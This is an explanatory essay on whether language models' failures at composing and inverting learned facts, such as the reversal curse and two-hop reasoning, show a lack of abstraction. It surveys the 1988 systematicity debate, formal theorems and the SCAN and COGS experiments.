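# Tests of composition and inversion as evidence about abstraction in language models

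## The argument that models lack real abstractions

A composition test checks whether a language model can combine two pieces of knowledge that it learned separately. An inversion test checks whether it can use a piece of knowledge in the reverse of the direction in which it was learned. Language models have failed many tests of both kinds, sometimes on questions that look trivial to a person. Some critics conclude that the models have no real abstractions and answer by similarity to stored text. Their reasoning goes back to a dispute in the 1980s over whether neural networks could serve as a theory of the human mind, and much of the present disagreement repeats that dispute with larger networks.

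### How a model comes to know things

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Language models get their name from the task of next-token prediction, in which the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might follow. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "To be or not to", after which a model might put the highest probability on "be". To write something longer, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

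After this first stage, a model continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, such as requests paired with good replies. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on sentences about invented people and then question it, knowing exactly which facts about them the training texts contained and how they were worded.

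A model can draw on knowledge in the weights, which it retains from training, and knowledge in context, which the current prompt supplies. A model asked only who Tom Cruise's mother is must answer from its weights, but if the user first pastes in a paragraph about his family that includes her name, the answer is already in the prompt. Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer, makes this distinction somewhat less clear. Asked for Peter's grandfather, a model may first write that Peter's father is Paul and that Paul's father is Mark. These steps are then part of the context, so the model can take the final answer, "Mark", from visible text instead of recovering it from its weights.

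The argument from composition and inversion rests on how trained models behave. This makes it better than inferring that models lack abstractions because a system trained to predict words does nothing except predict words. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. The training task does not fully describe what a system does, and fine-tuning adds other tasks.

### Abstraction, composition and inversion

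There is no generally accepted definition of abstraction. A workable minimal definition is an internal state that represents a rule, relation or concept separately from particular instances, and that the system can apply to new instances. Whether abstraction requires more than this is disputed.

The relation between fathers and sons illustrates composition and inversion. Suppose F(a, b) means "a is the father of b", and someone learns two facts about strangers, F(Mark, Paul) and F(Paul, Peter). Composition joins relations end to end. Joining F to itself gives a relation G, where G(a, c) holds whenever F(a, b) and F(b, c) hold for some b. G means "paternal grandfather of", and G(Mark, Peter) follows although nobody has stated it. Inversion reverses a relation. F⁻¹(b, a) holds exactly when F(a, b) does, so F⁻¹ means "son of", and Paul is the son of Mark. One direction can be harder than the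 other. Peter has one father, but Mark may have four sons, so a fair test has to allow for several right answers to the inverse question.

Compositional generalisation is the ability to correctly handle new combinations of parts learned separately. The combinations must be new because someone who has read that Mark is Peter's grandfather can repeat it without composing anything.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) uses "invertible" in an unrelated sense. The paper proves that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states in a transformer, the standard design for language models, and it reconstructs exact prompts from such states. Recovering the input text in this way has no bearing on whether a model that can name Paul's father can also name Mark's son.

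### The argument in premises

With these terms the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. A system that has an abstraction of a relation can combine it with other relations that it knows, and can run it backwards, including on cases that it has not met before.
2. Language models often fail to combine relations that they know, and often fail to run them backwards.
3. So language models do not have abstractions of those relations.

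The conclusion follows only if a model that fails a test is unable to do what the test requires. The first premise is about what a system can do, and wrong answers alone don't establish that. Cognitive scientists call what a system can do in principle its competence, and what it does under test conditions its performance. The word "often" in the second premise is also a problem. A model that gets seven out of ten new combinations right doesn't behave as expected of a system that has the rule or of one that lacks it, and the argument includes no threshold for classifying it. The conclusion also strictly covers only the relations tested, though critics usually apply it to language models in general.

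Even with those repairs, the argument's first premise, if true, means only that failing a test shows that the abstraction is absent. People easily confuse this with the converse, that passing a test shows that the abstraction is present, which needs its own defence. A spreadsheet with fathers in one column and sons in the other can be used to answer questions in both directions without error, but nobody credits it with a concept of fatherhood. The philosopher Ned Block made the same point about conversation in 1981, with an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner observe that language models are not literally like this, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only so much. But a model can still pass a test because the test items, or close variants of them, were in its training data,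 or because some superficial cue correlates with the right answer. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. Millière and Buckner conclude that performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence.

The two claims are logically independent, and in practice some people accept only one of them. A critic who attributes every success to memorisation and every failure to a missing abstraction accepts the first claim and rejects the second. This position is consistent, but it means the tests can only count against the models, so the critic should explain what evidence would count in their favour. Similarly, an enthusiast who credits every success and excuses every failure should explain what evidence would count against the models.

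### Composition and the challenge of 1988

The composition half of the argument comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. They attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a network of simple units that pass activation to one another. The rival view they defended, which they called Classical, explains thinking as operations on symbols that have parts, much as a computer program operates on structured data. Both camps accepted that minds contain representations, but they disagreed about whether those representations have an internal syntax.

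The main argument starts from systematicity, the claim that whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. (The philosopher Gareth Evans had earlier proposed a similar requirement for thinkers, the Generality Constraint.) Fodor and Pylyshyn ask the reader to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. Someone could learn from it how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because any part of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. Native speakers who can say one of these sentences can always say the other.

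They explain the difference by structure. Suppose that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, that "loves" is a transitive verb, and that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. These rules produce four sentences, including "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl", and anyone who knows the rules can understand all four. If each sentence were a single item with no parts, understanding one would help with the next no more than understanding "rabbit" helps with "tree". The same reasoning applies to thoughts. If anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, the simplest explanation is that the two mental representations consist of the same parts in a different arrangement.

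An older argument for the same conclusion began from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could deny that people have this ability, since nobody ever understands more than a finite number of sentences. The argument from systematicity does not need this idealisation, so *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) calls it the stronger of the two.

A word must also make roughly the same contribution to meaning wherever it occurs, which Fodor and Pylyshyn call the principle of compositionality. Idioms violate this principle, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". One of their examples is a simple composition test. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference works only if "slower than" stands for the same relation both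 times. If the phrase meant something slightly different with each pair of nouns, a system could store both facts but would have no basis for combining them. They add that calling the two meanings similar does not help much unless someone can specify a kind of similarity that guarantees the conclusion. Present-day critics mean something close to this when they say that a language model has facts about a relation but no abstraction of it.

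Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network with a node for "a bears R to b" need not have one for "b bears R to a". A designer can include both or only one. Similarly, a network can infer "P" from "P and Q and R" while being unable to infer it from "P and Q", and in principle a mind could draw such conclusions only from premises it acquired on a certain day of the week. They anticipated the reply that connectionists could simply build networks without these gaps. They answered that connectionists must also name a mechanism that prevents the gaps, and that the only known one was a system of structured symbols.

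Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that even when a network answers one case correctly, its architecture gives no reason to expect correct answers in related cases. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey, stresses that they meant compositionality as a property of the system of representations. A score on a behavioural test is sometimes only weak evidence about that property.

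Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore posed a dilemma for connectionism. If a network has only unstructured representations with associations between them, it cannot explain systematicity. If it has structured representations and processes that respond to the structure, it merely implements a symbol system, as the circuits of a computer implement a program. They did not object in principle to the second option, but they thought it would make connectionism uninteresting as a theory of the mind, since the symbol system would provide all of the psychological explanation.

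Only the first half of the dilemma, the charge that networks fail to be systematic, supports the view that language models lack abstractions. The second half, that networks merely implement a symbol system, disappointed connectionists who had promised a new theory of cognition. But a network that implements a symbol system has representations of relations that it can apply to any suitable pair of things, so it has abstractions by almost anyone's standard. If a language model were such a network, the answer to whether it has the concept of a father would be yes.

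In an early reply, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists did not reject structured representation and had made many attempts to build it into networks. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued instead that compositional representations do not guarantee systematicity either, an objection discussed in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For example, a symbol system whose rules allow "John" only as the subject of a sentence can build "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". If Aizawa is right, the first premise of the critics' argument is less secure than it looks, since a system might have the parts and still lack a rule for combining them in the other order.

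In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue that neural networks have not met the standard of systematicity, by which someone understands "John saw Mary" if and only if they understand "Mary saw John". They found that the best-known candidate struggles with rules only slightly different from those in its training. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that the gap in compositionality between networks and people remains but is smaller than it has ever been. It adds that people themselves use shortcuts that depart from the symbolic ideal. Millière and Buckner trace much of this disagreement to whether models are compared with an ideal symbol system, whose competence is guaranteed, or with actual people, whose performance is less consistent. An unsystematic error counts heavily against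 a model in the first comparison but might even count as a resemblance in the second.

### Inversion and the reversal curse

The best-known advocate of the argument today is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose general charge predates the inversion results. In *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3* (2022), he described the comprehension of models like OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) as "lacking in genuine abstraction". He cited Yasaman Razeghi and Sameer Singh's finding that the accuracy of such models in arithmetic depended heavily on how closely a test item resembled examples in the training data. Marcus inferred that the models learn addition piecemeal, whereas a pocket calculator has the operation itself. He also cited a study in which a very large network reached no more than 80 per cent on simple three-digit problems. By 2026, however, leading models had matched or exceeded human performance on benchmarks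 of advanced mathematics, according to Millière and Buckner. Critics can therefore no longer base the argument on wrong answers in arithmetic, though high scores do not show that the newer models add by a general rule.

In 2023 Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a cleaner example, which they called the reversal curse. A model trained only on "A is B" usually cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Marcus welcomed the finding in his newsletter. He argued that the training data must contain billions of examples of symmetrical relationships, yet the system fails on an elementary one. Evans had sent him a comparison in which models that had memorised in training that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's parent failed when asked whose parent she is, but succeeded when the prompt included the fact. Marcus attributed the success to template matching. He stressed that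 the models could not apply in one setting an abstraction they seemed to have in another, and he blamed the lack of explicit variables in such networks.

Marcus argues partly by analogy with mathematics. The numbers 3, 5 and 7 fit the conjecture that all odd numbers are prime, but 9 refutes it, and he thinks one clear failure should likewise outweigh many successes. A counterexample does refute a universal claim, such as the claim that a model can reverse any fact it knows. But "this model has an abstraction of parenthood" is a universal claim of that sort only if one already accepts the argument's first premise, that whoever has the abstraction can always apply it in reverse. Marcus also argues that human memory lapses do not excuse the models' failures, because nobody would accept a less accurate calculator on the ground that people are inaccurate too. That is a reasonable standard for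 a product, but human lapses are still relevant to whether models have abstractions. People have abstractions if anything does, so if they also fail to reverse some of what they know, such a failure cannot by itself show that an abstraction is missing.

The reversal curse is less closely connected to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument than Marcus suggests when he says they directly anticipated it. Their pairs describe different states of affairs. For example, an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. An inversion test instead describes a single state of affairs in two ways. Inverting the relation in "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise" restates the same fact, whereas swapping the names produces a falsehood, which a model may understand perfectly well.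 A model could therefore be fully systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 sense and still suffer from the reversal curse.

Their point about inference is the closer precedent. They held that a mind that draws an inference in one case should draw it in others of the same logical type, and their joke about Tuesdays was about minds that don't. A language model that reverses facts from its prompt but not facts from its training has a broadly similar gap, except that its inferences depend on the source of the premise rather than the day of the week.

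The argument soon took a stronger form in online discussions of AI, where some participants offered the reversal curse as proof that language models learn in a fundamentally different way from people. They said that a person who is told that A is B immediately updates their picture of the world and so also knows that B is A, whereas training a model on the same sentence only strengthens its tendency to produce certain words after certain others. Others replied that this overstates human ability, since people often have to practise flashcards in both directions, and that some transfer in models might be weak rather than absent.

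Evans's comparison shows that "proof" is certainly too strong a word. A model that is told in its prompt who Tom Cruise's mother is, and then names Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, has inverted the relation. Perhaps it used a template, as Marcus says, but that template applies to names in general, so it is hard to say how it differs from a modest abstraction of the relation. The failure with facts from training suggests only that the model did not store the particular fact in a form it can retrieve from either name. A system can have a good grasp of "mother of" and still have a badly indexed record of who is whose mother. To infer a missing abstraction from the reversal curse, one needs a much stronger first premise, that a system with the abstraction can invert the relation for every fact it retains, however it retains it.

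The failure can also be read as a failure of abstraction, but about a person rather than a relation. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) attributes it to transformers' weakness in conceptual binding, the forming of unified long-term knowledge from information scattered across a network. The paper traces the problem to the way models in realistic settings work from names in the text instead of processing concepts directly. On this account, the model lacks a single concept of Mary Lee Pfeiffer that it can use both when her name is in the question and when it is the answer, even though it may understand motherhood well.

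## What theory predicts about composition and inversion

The very small memory below shows how a system can hold a fact and still fail tests of both composition and inversion. It is only an illustration, but researchers do analyse parts of real language models as similar tables.

Take Peter, his father Paul and Paul's father Mark, and give each of them a vector (a list of numbers) of length one: a for Peter, b for Paul, c for Mark. The vectors stand at right angles to one another, so aᵀa = 1 and aᵀb = 0, where aᵀb measures how far two vectors overlap. The matrix b aᵀ then turns a into b, and turns anything at right angles to a into zero. Adding two such matrices stores both facts:

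W = b aᵀ + c bᵀ

| | from Peter (a) | from Paul (b) | from Mark (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| to Peter (a) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to Paul (b) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to Mark (c) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying a person's vector by W gives their father's vector. Peter's vector is a, and Wa = b, the vector for his father, Paul. Finding Peter's grandfather, Mark, takes two multiplications, W(Wa) = Wb = c. A system that can multiply only once can find Paul but not Mark, unless someone stores the grandfather as a third fact by putting a 1 in Peter's column and Mark's row.

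Now ask whose father Mark is. Multiplying by W gives nothing, because Wc = 0. But the transpose Wᵀ, which is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, gives Wᵀc = b, so Mark's son is Paul. All the information needed for the answer was in W from the start, and the memory lacked only a way to read it out backwards. (If Mark had a second son with vector d, Wᵀc would be b + d, a blend of two right answers.)

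### Why next-token training runs one way

Next-token prediction fills in such a table in one direction. Suppose a model trains on "Peter's father is Paul". The loss, which training reduces, has one term for each token, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token after the preceding text. One term is −log p(Paul | Peter's father is), so training makes "Paul" more probable after those words. The term for "Peter" measures how well the model predicts that name from the text before the sentence, where Paul doesn't appear. So no term rewards a higher probability of "Peter" after "Paul's son is", although that probability may change because all predictions share the same weights.

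Bayes' rule connects the two directions, since the probability of A given B is proportional to the probability of B given A times the probability of A. Someone with a list of names could therefore find Paul's son by asking the model who each person's father is and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "Paul". In the toy memory, this means computing bᵀWx for every person x, which gives the entries of Wᵀb. But a model makes only one prediction when it answers an ordinary question, and next-token training does not particularly favor learning to run such a search internally.

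The direction of the reversal curse comes from the order of the words in the training text, not from a built-in preference for reading forwards. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues formally that next-token training on a fully reversed corpus is the same problem as training on the original, apart from a relabelling of tokens and positions. (This assumes that the tokenizer would split reversed text in the mirror-image way, which is only roughly true.) A model trained on reversed text should then also have the reversal curse, but in the opposite direction. Sahasrabudhe suspects that this symmetry is part of the cause of the curse. The paper has no experiments to support this, and it seems doubtful, since the symmetry concerns whole corpora and the curse concerns single facts that occur in one order.

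### Formal results on reversal

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved theorems about two small models. The simpler model reads one token and predicts the next. Its score for token y after token x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix of weights and each token has a fixed random vector, so it is close to the toy memory with learned entries. The training set contains many pairs in both orders (an author followed by a book, and the book followed by the author) and one pair in a single order. Write L for the training loss and L_rev for the loss on the missing reverse. With high probability, at every moment of training,

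L_rev(now) / L_rev(start) ≥ (L(now) / L(start))^ε

where ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, for instance, training could cut its own loss to a millionth of the starting value while the reverse loss stayed above 87 per cent of where it began. The result also covers a model that starts from earlier training, provided that it starts near chance on the new pairs.

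Their second model is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A", in which the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. They prove, assuming among other things that the weights start at zero, that the probability of the right answer approaches 1 during training for every sentence in the training set. For a reverse sentence left out of the training set, the probability does not exceed 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the model does no better than chance. Zhu and colleagues attribute this failure to asymmetry, meaning that training raises the weight from A to B but does not change the weight from B to A. They derive a similar failure for composition. A model that learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences gives C no more than a chance probability when asked directly where A leads in two steps.

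The theorem implies little about networks that can represent a relation, because the transformer it describes cannot. In the formula that Zhu and colleagues derive for its predictions, the arrow drops out and only the first token matters, so it gives the same answer to "A →" and "A ←". It saw many other pairs in both orders, which was evidence that the two arrows are inverses, but it could not use that evidence. Zhu and colleagues' experiments are more informative, because the same failure appeared in a 24-layer transformer, which could in principle have used the arrow.

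Changing the training task helps separate the effect of next-token prediction from that of the transformer design. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides, are much less prone to the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that hiding A in "A is B" forces the model to predict A from B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, find this explanation incomplete. The blank comes before B in the training example ("___ is B") but after B in the reverse question ("B is ___"), and learning to fill the first need not help with the second.

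For a one-layer model, Jeon and colleagues close the gap by splitting B's support for A into two factors, α × Y_AB. The factor α is the share of the blank's attention that goes to B's position, and it varies with B's distance and direction from the blank. Y_AB is an entry in a table like W and does not depend on B's position in the sentence. They proved three things about these factors.

- Training on "___ is B" raises Y_AB.
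- Under RoPE, the commonest scheme for encoding positions, the attention scores in the two orders correlate positively on average, so the reverse question can often still reach the entry. The proof requires equal distances and a statistical assumption about the internal vectors, which they call an idealisation and have not established for practical models.
- A small training step on the forward sentence, so far as it changes the entries for B, also lowers the loss on the reverse question.

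In the same framework, next-token training on "A is B" does not change the entries for B, because the model never uses B to predict another word. If those entries start at zero, the probability of the reverse answer stays at chance however long training lasts.

Jeon and colleagues tested the account by changing only the position scheme in one-layer models. With sequences of ten tokens, every version scored at least 98 per cent in the forward direction. Reverse accuracy was 11.5 per cent with a scheme that mixes position into the stored content, 43.1 per cent with RoPE, and 99.8 per cent with ALiBi, under which the two attention scores correlate perfectly. A one-layer next-token model scored zero.

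Even 99.8 per cent is not evidence that a model understands inverse relations, because the entry links B to A whatever the question is. After a model has learned "Peter's father is Paul", the link that helps it name Paul's son would also favour Peter when the question is who Paul's father is. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain how a model learns what an inverse relation means, or when this kind of reuse does harm.

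Next-token training can also fill the reverse entry. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, studied a one-layer transformer trained on forward facts alone and proved that it gives the right reverse answer the same score as the other candidates of its kind. If the training set also contains sentences of the form "A is A", the right answer scores higher than the others, even though those sentences contain no information about who is related to whom.

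This happens because many different tables fit the same training data, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends in this model to find those with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is a measure of size that is low when rows and columns repeat one another. In a simplified case with one pair, the forward fact requires a 1 in A's column and B's row, and the smallest table that satisfies this has zeros everywhere else. Adding the identity sentences requires two more 1s, from A to A and from B to B, which leaves only the reverse entry free. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if that entry is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so the smallest table now includes the reverse link.

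The theorem needs strong assumptions. Ma and colleagues fix attention so that the name and the relation count equally, and they make the names' vectors perpendicular to one another. They also set the vector for the inverse relation to the exact negative of the forward one, because relations often correspond to directions among learned word vectors. The model is therefore given the fact that "wife" is the inverse of "husband" and has to work out only which wife belongs to which husband, though this is still the part that the reversal curse concerns. In a pretrained model with a billion weights, their method raised reverse accuracy from near zero to about half, but only with sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The plainer "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work.

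### Why composition depends on the order of the layers

The toy memory found Peter's grandfather by using W twice. A transformer that answers without writing anything first can't reuse its weights this way, because the text passes once through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights. Each layer adds its result to what it received. If the first layer stores b aᵀ (Peter's father is Paul) and the second stores c bᵀ (Paul's father is Mark), then starting from a, the first layer adds b, and the second responds to b by adding c. If we swap the layers, the one that stores c bᵀ receives only a and adds nothing, and the other then adds b. The pass ends at Paul because the layer that stores his father ran before b was added.

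Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found signs of this in several openly available models. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues copied internal states into a second prompt, which led the model to describe in words what each state encoded. When LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered such questions correctly, the middle item first became readable around layer 8 on average and the final answer around layer 17. For questions that models got wrong even though they had stored both facts, they then copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which in effect gave the model more layers to work with. In up to 66 per cent of these cases, some choice of layers produced the right answer. Because any successful choice counted, this figure overstates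 what a single fixed choice of layers would achieve, but it is still good evidence that a model can fail to combine two facts it has stored.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) also derived a numerical prediction from this explanation in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. If facts were stored at random depths, half of all pairs would be in the right order, so a model should answer about 50 per cent of two-hop questions correctly, or more if it stores some facts in several places. But when they fine-tuned models on invented facts, direct answers to two-hop questions stayed at chance. They then forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first fact of each pair into the early layers and the second into the middle ones, and the model still failed. So the wrong order can't be the whole explanation, at least for facts learned through fine-tuning.

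Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, doubt that models generally work through a chain of facts one layer group at a time. In chains of two facts, they found that the items became readable in the expected order. But in chains of four in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the end of the question, while the first middle item became readable only at layer 5.6, at the end of the subject's name. They suggest that early layers recall many related items at once and later layers select among them. Their interventions indicate that this early recall influences the answer, more so in weaker models and longer chains. An answer that becomes readable before the middle items may well come from a direct association between the first and last items, in which case the model did not combine the facts to reach it.

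### A limit on combining facts from the prompt

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit of another kind, which holds however the model was trained. Their prompt lists everyone's mother (a function g), then everyone's profession (a function f), and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. Each function has n possible inputs. A single attention layer has H heads, which are units that each collect information from the rest of the text, and it works with vectors of dimension d and numbers of p bits. Such a layer can't answer every question of this form correctly if

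n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

The proof imagines three people. Faye has the table for f, Grace has the table for g, and Xavier has the name x and must work out f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace sends g(x). Faye doesn't know which entry Xavier will need, so her message has to determine her whole table. There are nⁿ possible tables, so this takes n log₂ n bits. With fewer bits, at least two tables produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which is right where they differ. An attention layer is in Xavier's position because each head delivers only a weighted average of the tokens. The tokens that list f contribute d numbers per head for the weighted sum and one for the total weight, or H(d + 1)p bits over all heads.

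For example, with 32 heads, 128 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the limit takes effect only at about 5,300 people, when the prompt would have more than 10,000 sentences. At 10,000 people the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 17 per cent, and this guaranteed minimum never exceeds a third.

Peng and colleagues call function composition "an inherent weakness of the Transformer architecture", but their theorem supports a much weaker claim. They acknowledge that it breaks down for more than one layer and that g hardly matters in the proof. Much the same argument applies to a single lookup, such as finding Einstein's birthplace in a long list, if the answer has to appear at the last token. The bottleneck is therefore carrying information to the right place, and it has little to do with combining relations. Besides, the theorem concerns facts in the prompt, whereas the failures critics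 cite mostly involve facts in the weights.

Later work extends the result. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) treats each layer as one round of messages and proves that a task that chains functions is hard for transformers with L layers. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) applies the one-layer argument to state-space models, a rival to the transformer. Peng and colleagues also show that transformers with any fixed number of layers can't reliably solve certain problems at every size, such as deciding whether a series of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. This result depends on an unproven but widely accepted conjecture about computer memory, and it applies only beyond some unknown size.

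Chain of thought eases the one-layer limit. Once a model has written that John's mother is Helen, the layer can look for her name in the list. Writing the intermediate answer also helps with facts stored in the weights. A written "Paul" enters the next pass at the first layer, so it no longer matters whether the fact about Paul's father is stored above or below the fact about Peter's. In the toy memory, that next pass corresponds to the second multiplication by W. Longer chains need more written steps. Peng and colleagues proved that for sufficiently long chains of functions, the number of steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)), so this lower bound doubles when the number of people quadruples.

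### From small models to large ones

The toy memory shows that failing a test does not imply that the information is missing, since W returns nothing for Mark even though it contains the fact that Mark is Paul's father. But the toy memory is not evidence that a model that fails has the abstraction. W is only a list of pairs, like the spreadsheet of fathers and sons, so a critic can accept all of this mathematics and still hold that language models store facts about fathers without any general representation of fatherhood.

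The theorems are also a poor guide to how often large models fail. Most of the reversal results assume a single layer and single-token names, and such details can matter a great deal. When Ma and colleagues used single-token numbers as names, their billion-weight model reversed nearly all of the facts, but it reversed only about 10 per cent with three-token names. The estimate of 50 per cent from layer order is the closest of these results to a prediction for a full-sized model, and it was far too high for invented facts. Real facts pose a different difficulty, because ordinary text often states a fact in both directions or names someone's grandfather outright, and in those cases one-way training gives no reason to expect failure.

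## Experiments that train networks to compose

Researchers cannot search all of a large model's training data to confirm that a combination is new to it. They avoid this problem by training small networks from scratch, usually on an artificial language. They write the whole training set, so they know exactly which combinations it contains and can hold back the ones they want to test. They also train the same network several times with different random seeds, which set its starting weights and the order of its examples. If the score on new combinations varies widely between seeds, the data and the network's design do not by themselves determine what it learns.

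### SCAN and the missing verb

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced the best-known of these languages, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Its commands describe movements, and each command has one correct translation into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. With 13 words and six actions, SCAN has 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, which read a command one word at a time and update an internal state as they go. They tried 180 variants, and unless otherwise stated the figures below are averages over five runs of the variant that did best overall.

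When the test commands were chosen at random, the network translated 99.7 per cent of them correctly, and about 93 per cent even after training on only 4 per cent of the language. But these commands were new only in a weak sense, because the network mostly had to join parts it had already seen. Even with 2 per cent of the language in the training set, every simple command in the test (one without "and" or "after") had also occurred in training, eight times on average.

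Lake and Baroni then trained a network on "jump" only by itself, along with all the commands that use "walk", "run" and "look". On commands such as "jump twice", its accuracy was 0.08 per cent. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.0 per cent, apparently because the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of commands like "walk left", so the network had seen it in many sequences. In a typical run, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. The network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", a gap that is hard to imagine in a person.

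Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks lacked rules with variables, such as the rule that to translate "x twice" you translate x and repeat the result. But the network may have had a usable rule for applying "twice" to verbs and did not treat "jump" as a verb. Its internal state for "run" was close to its state for "look" (0.73 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), while its state for "jump" was not close to any other, with a highest value of 0.15. When Lake and Baroni added some composed "jump" commands to the training set of another variant, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38 per cent with eight examples and 88 per cent with 32. They took this gradual rise as a sign that the network had no all-or-nothing rule, but it would also fit a network that has the rule and only slowly learns that "jump" is a verb.

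Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) removed this ambiguity in *Rearranging the Familiar* by withholding a combination of familiar words. Their network was trained on "jump around left", "walk right" and thousands of similar commands, but never on a verb followed by "around right". It got 2.46 per cent of the withheld commands right, with a standard deviation of 2.68 points over five runs. When only "jump around right" was withheld and other verbs occurred with "around right", the score was 98.43 per cent. Training on "around right" with just one verb, "look", was enough for the network to handle "jump around right" almost perfectly, which Loula and colleagues describe as analogical generalisation from one verb to another. Without such an example, the network could not build "around right" from "around" and "right", although the parallel with "left" was present throughout the training set. On the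 simpler "opposite right", it averaged 47.62 per cent with a standard deviation of nearly 18 points, so the result depended heavily on the random seed.

Other work from these years further complicated the evidence. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better on SCAN than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors, a sign that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. It also cites an experiment that trained recurrent networks of the same design from different starting weights on a function-composition task. A small number of them learned to compose, which suggests that the design allows composition but ordinary training seldom produces it.

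### COGS

SCAN covers very little of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used English-like sentences, which a network has to translate into logical forms. "A cat smiled", for instance, becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

meaning that there is a cat and that it is the agent of a smiling event. The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and the test covers 21 kinds of gap with 1,000 sentences each.

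Most of the gaps are lexical, meaning that the test puts a familiar word in a familiar structure where it did not appear in training. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. In the structural gaps, the sentence structure itself is new. Phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but the test includes "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase modifies the subject. Another structural test nests clauses or phrases three to twelve levels deep, after training with at most two levels.

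The networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on new sentences of the kind they were trained on. On combinations withheld from training, a transformer averaged 35 per cent and two recurrent networks 32 and 16 per cent, with standard deviations of six to eight points between seeds. Nearly all the successes were on lexical cases, and accuracy on structural cases was at or near zero. The networks failed almost completely even on sentences with three to five nested clauses, which people understand, although people might not follow twelve. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Training on a hundred example sentences for each withheld word, instead of one, raised scores considerably, but only on the lexical cases.

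### How much depended on training details

The transformer's score of 35 per cent on COGS was low largely because training stopped too early. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) reran Kim and Linzen's code without its early stopping, which ends training once the score on held-out sentences of the familiar kind stops improving. Networks reach nearly 100 per cent on those sentences while their accuracy on new combinations is still climbing. This change raised accuracy on new combinations from 35 to 65 per cent. With further adjustments, including a different scaling of the vectors that represent words and positions, accuracy reached 81 per cent and was stable across seeds. In the original set-up, changing the seed from 1 to 2 had reduced it to 2.5 per cent.

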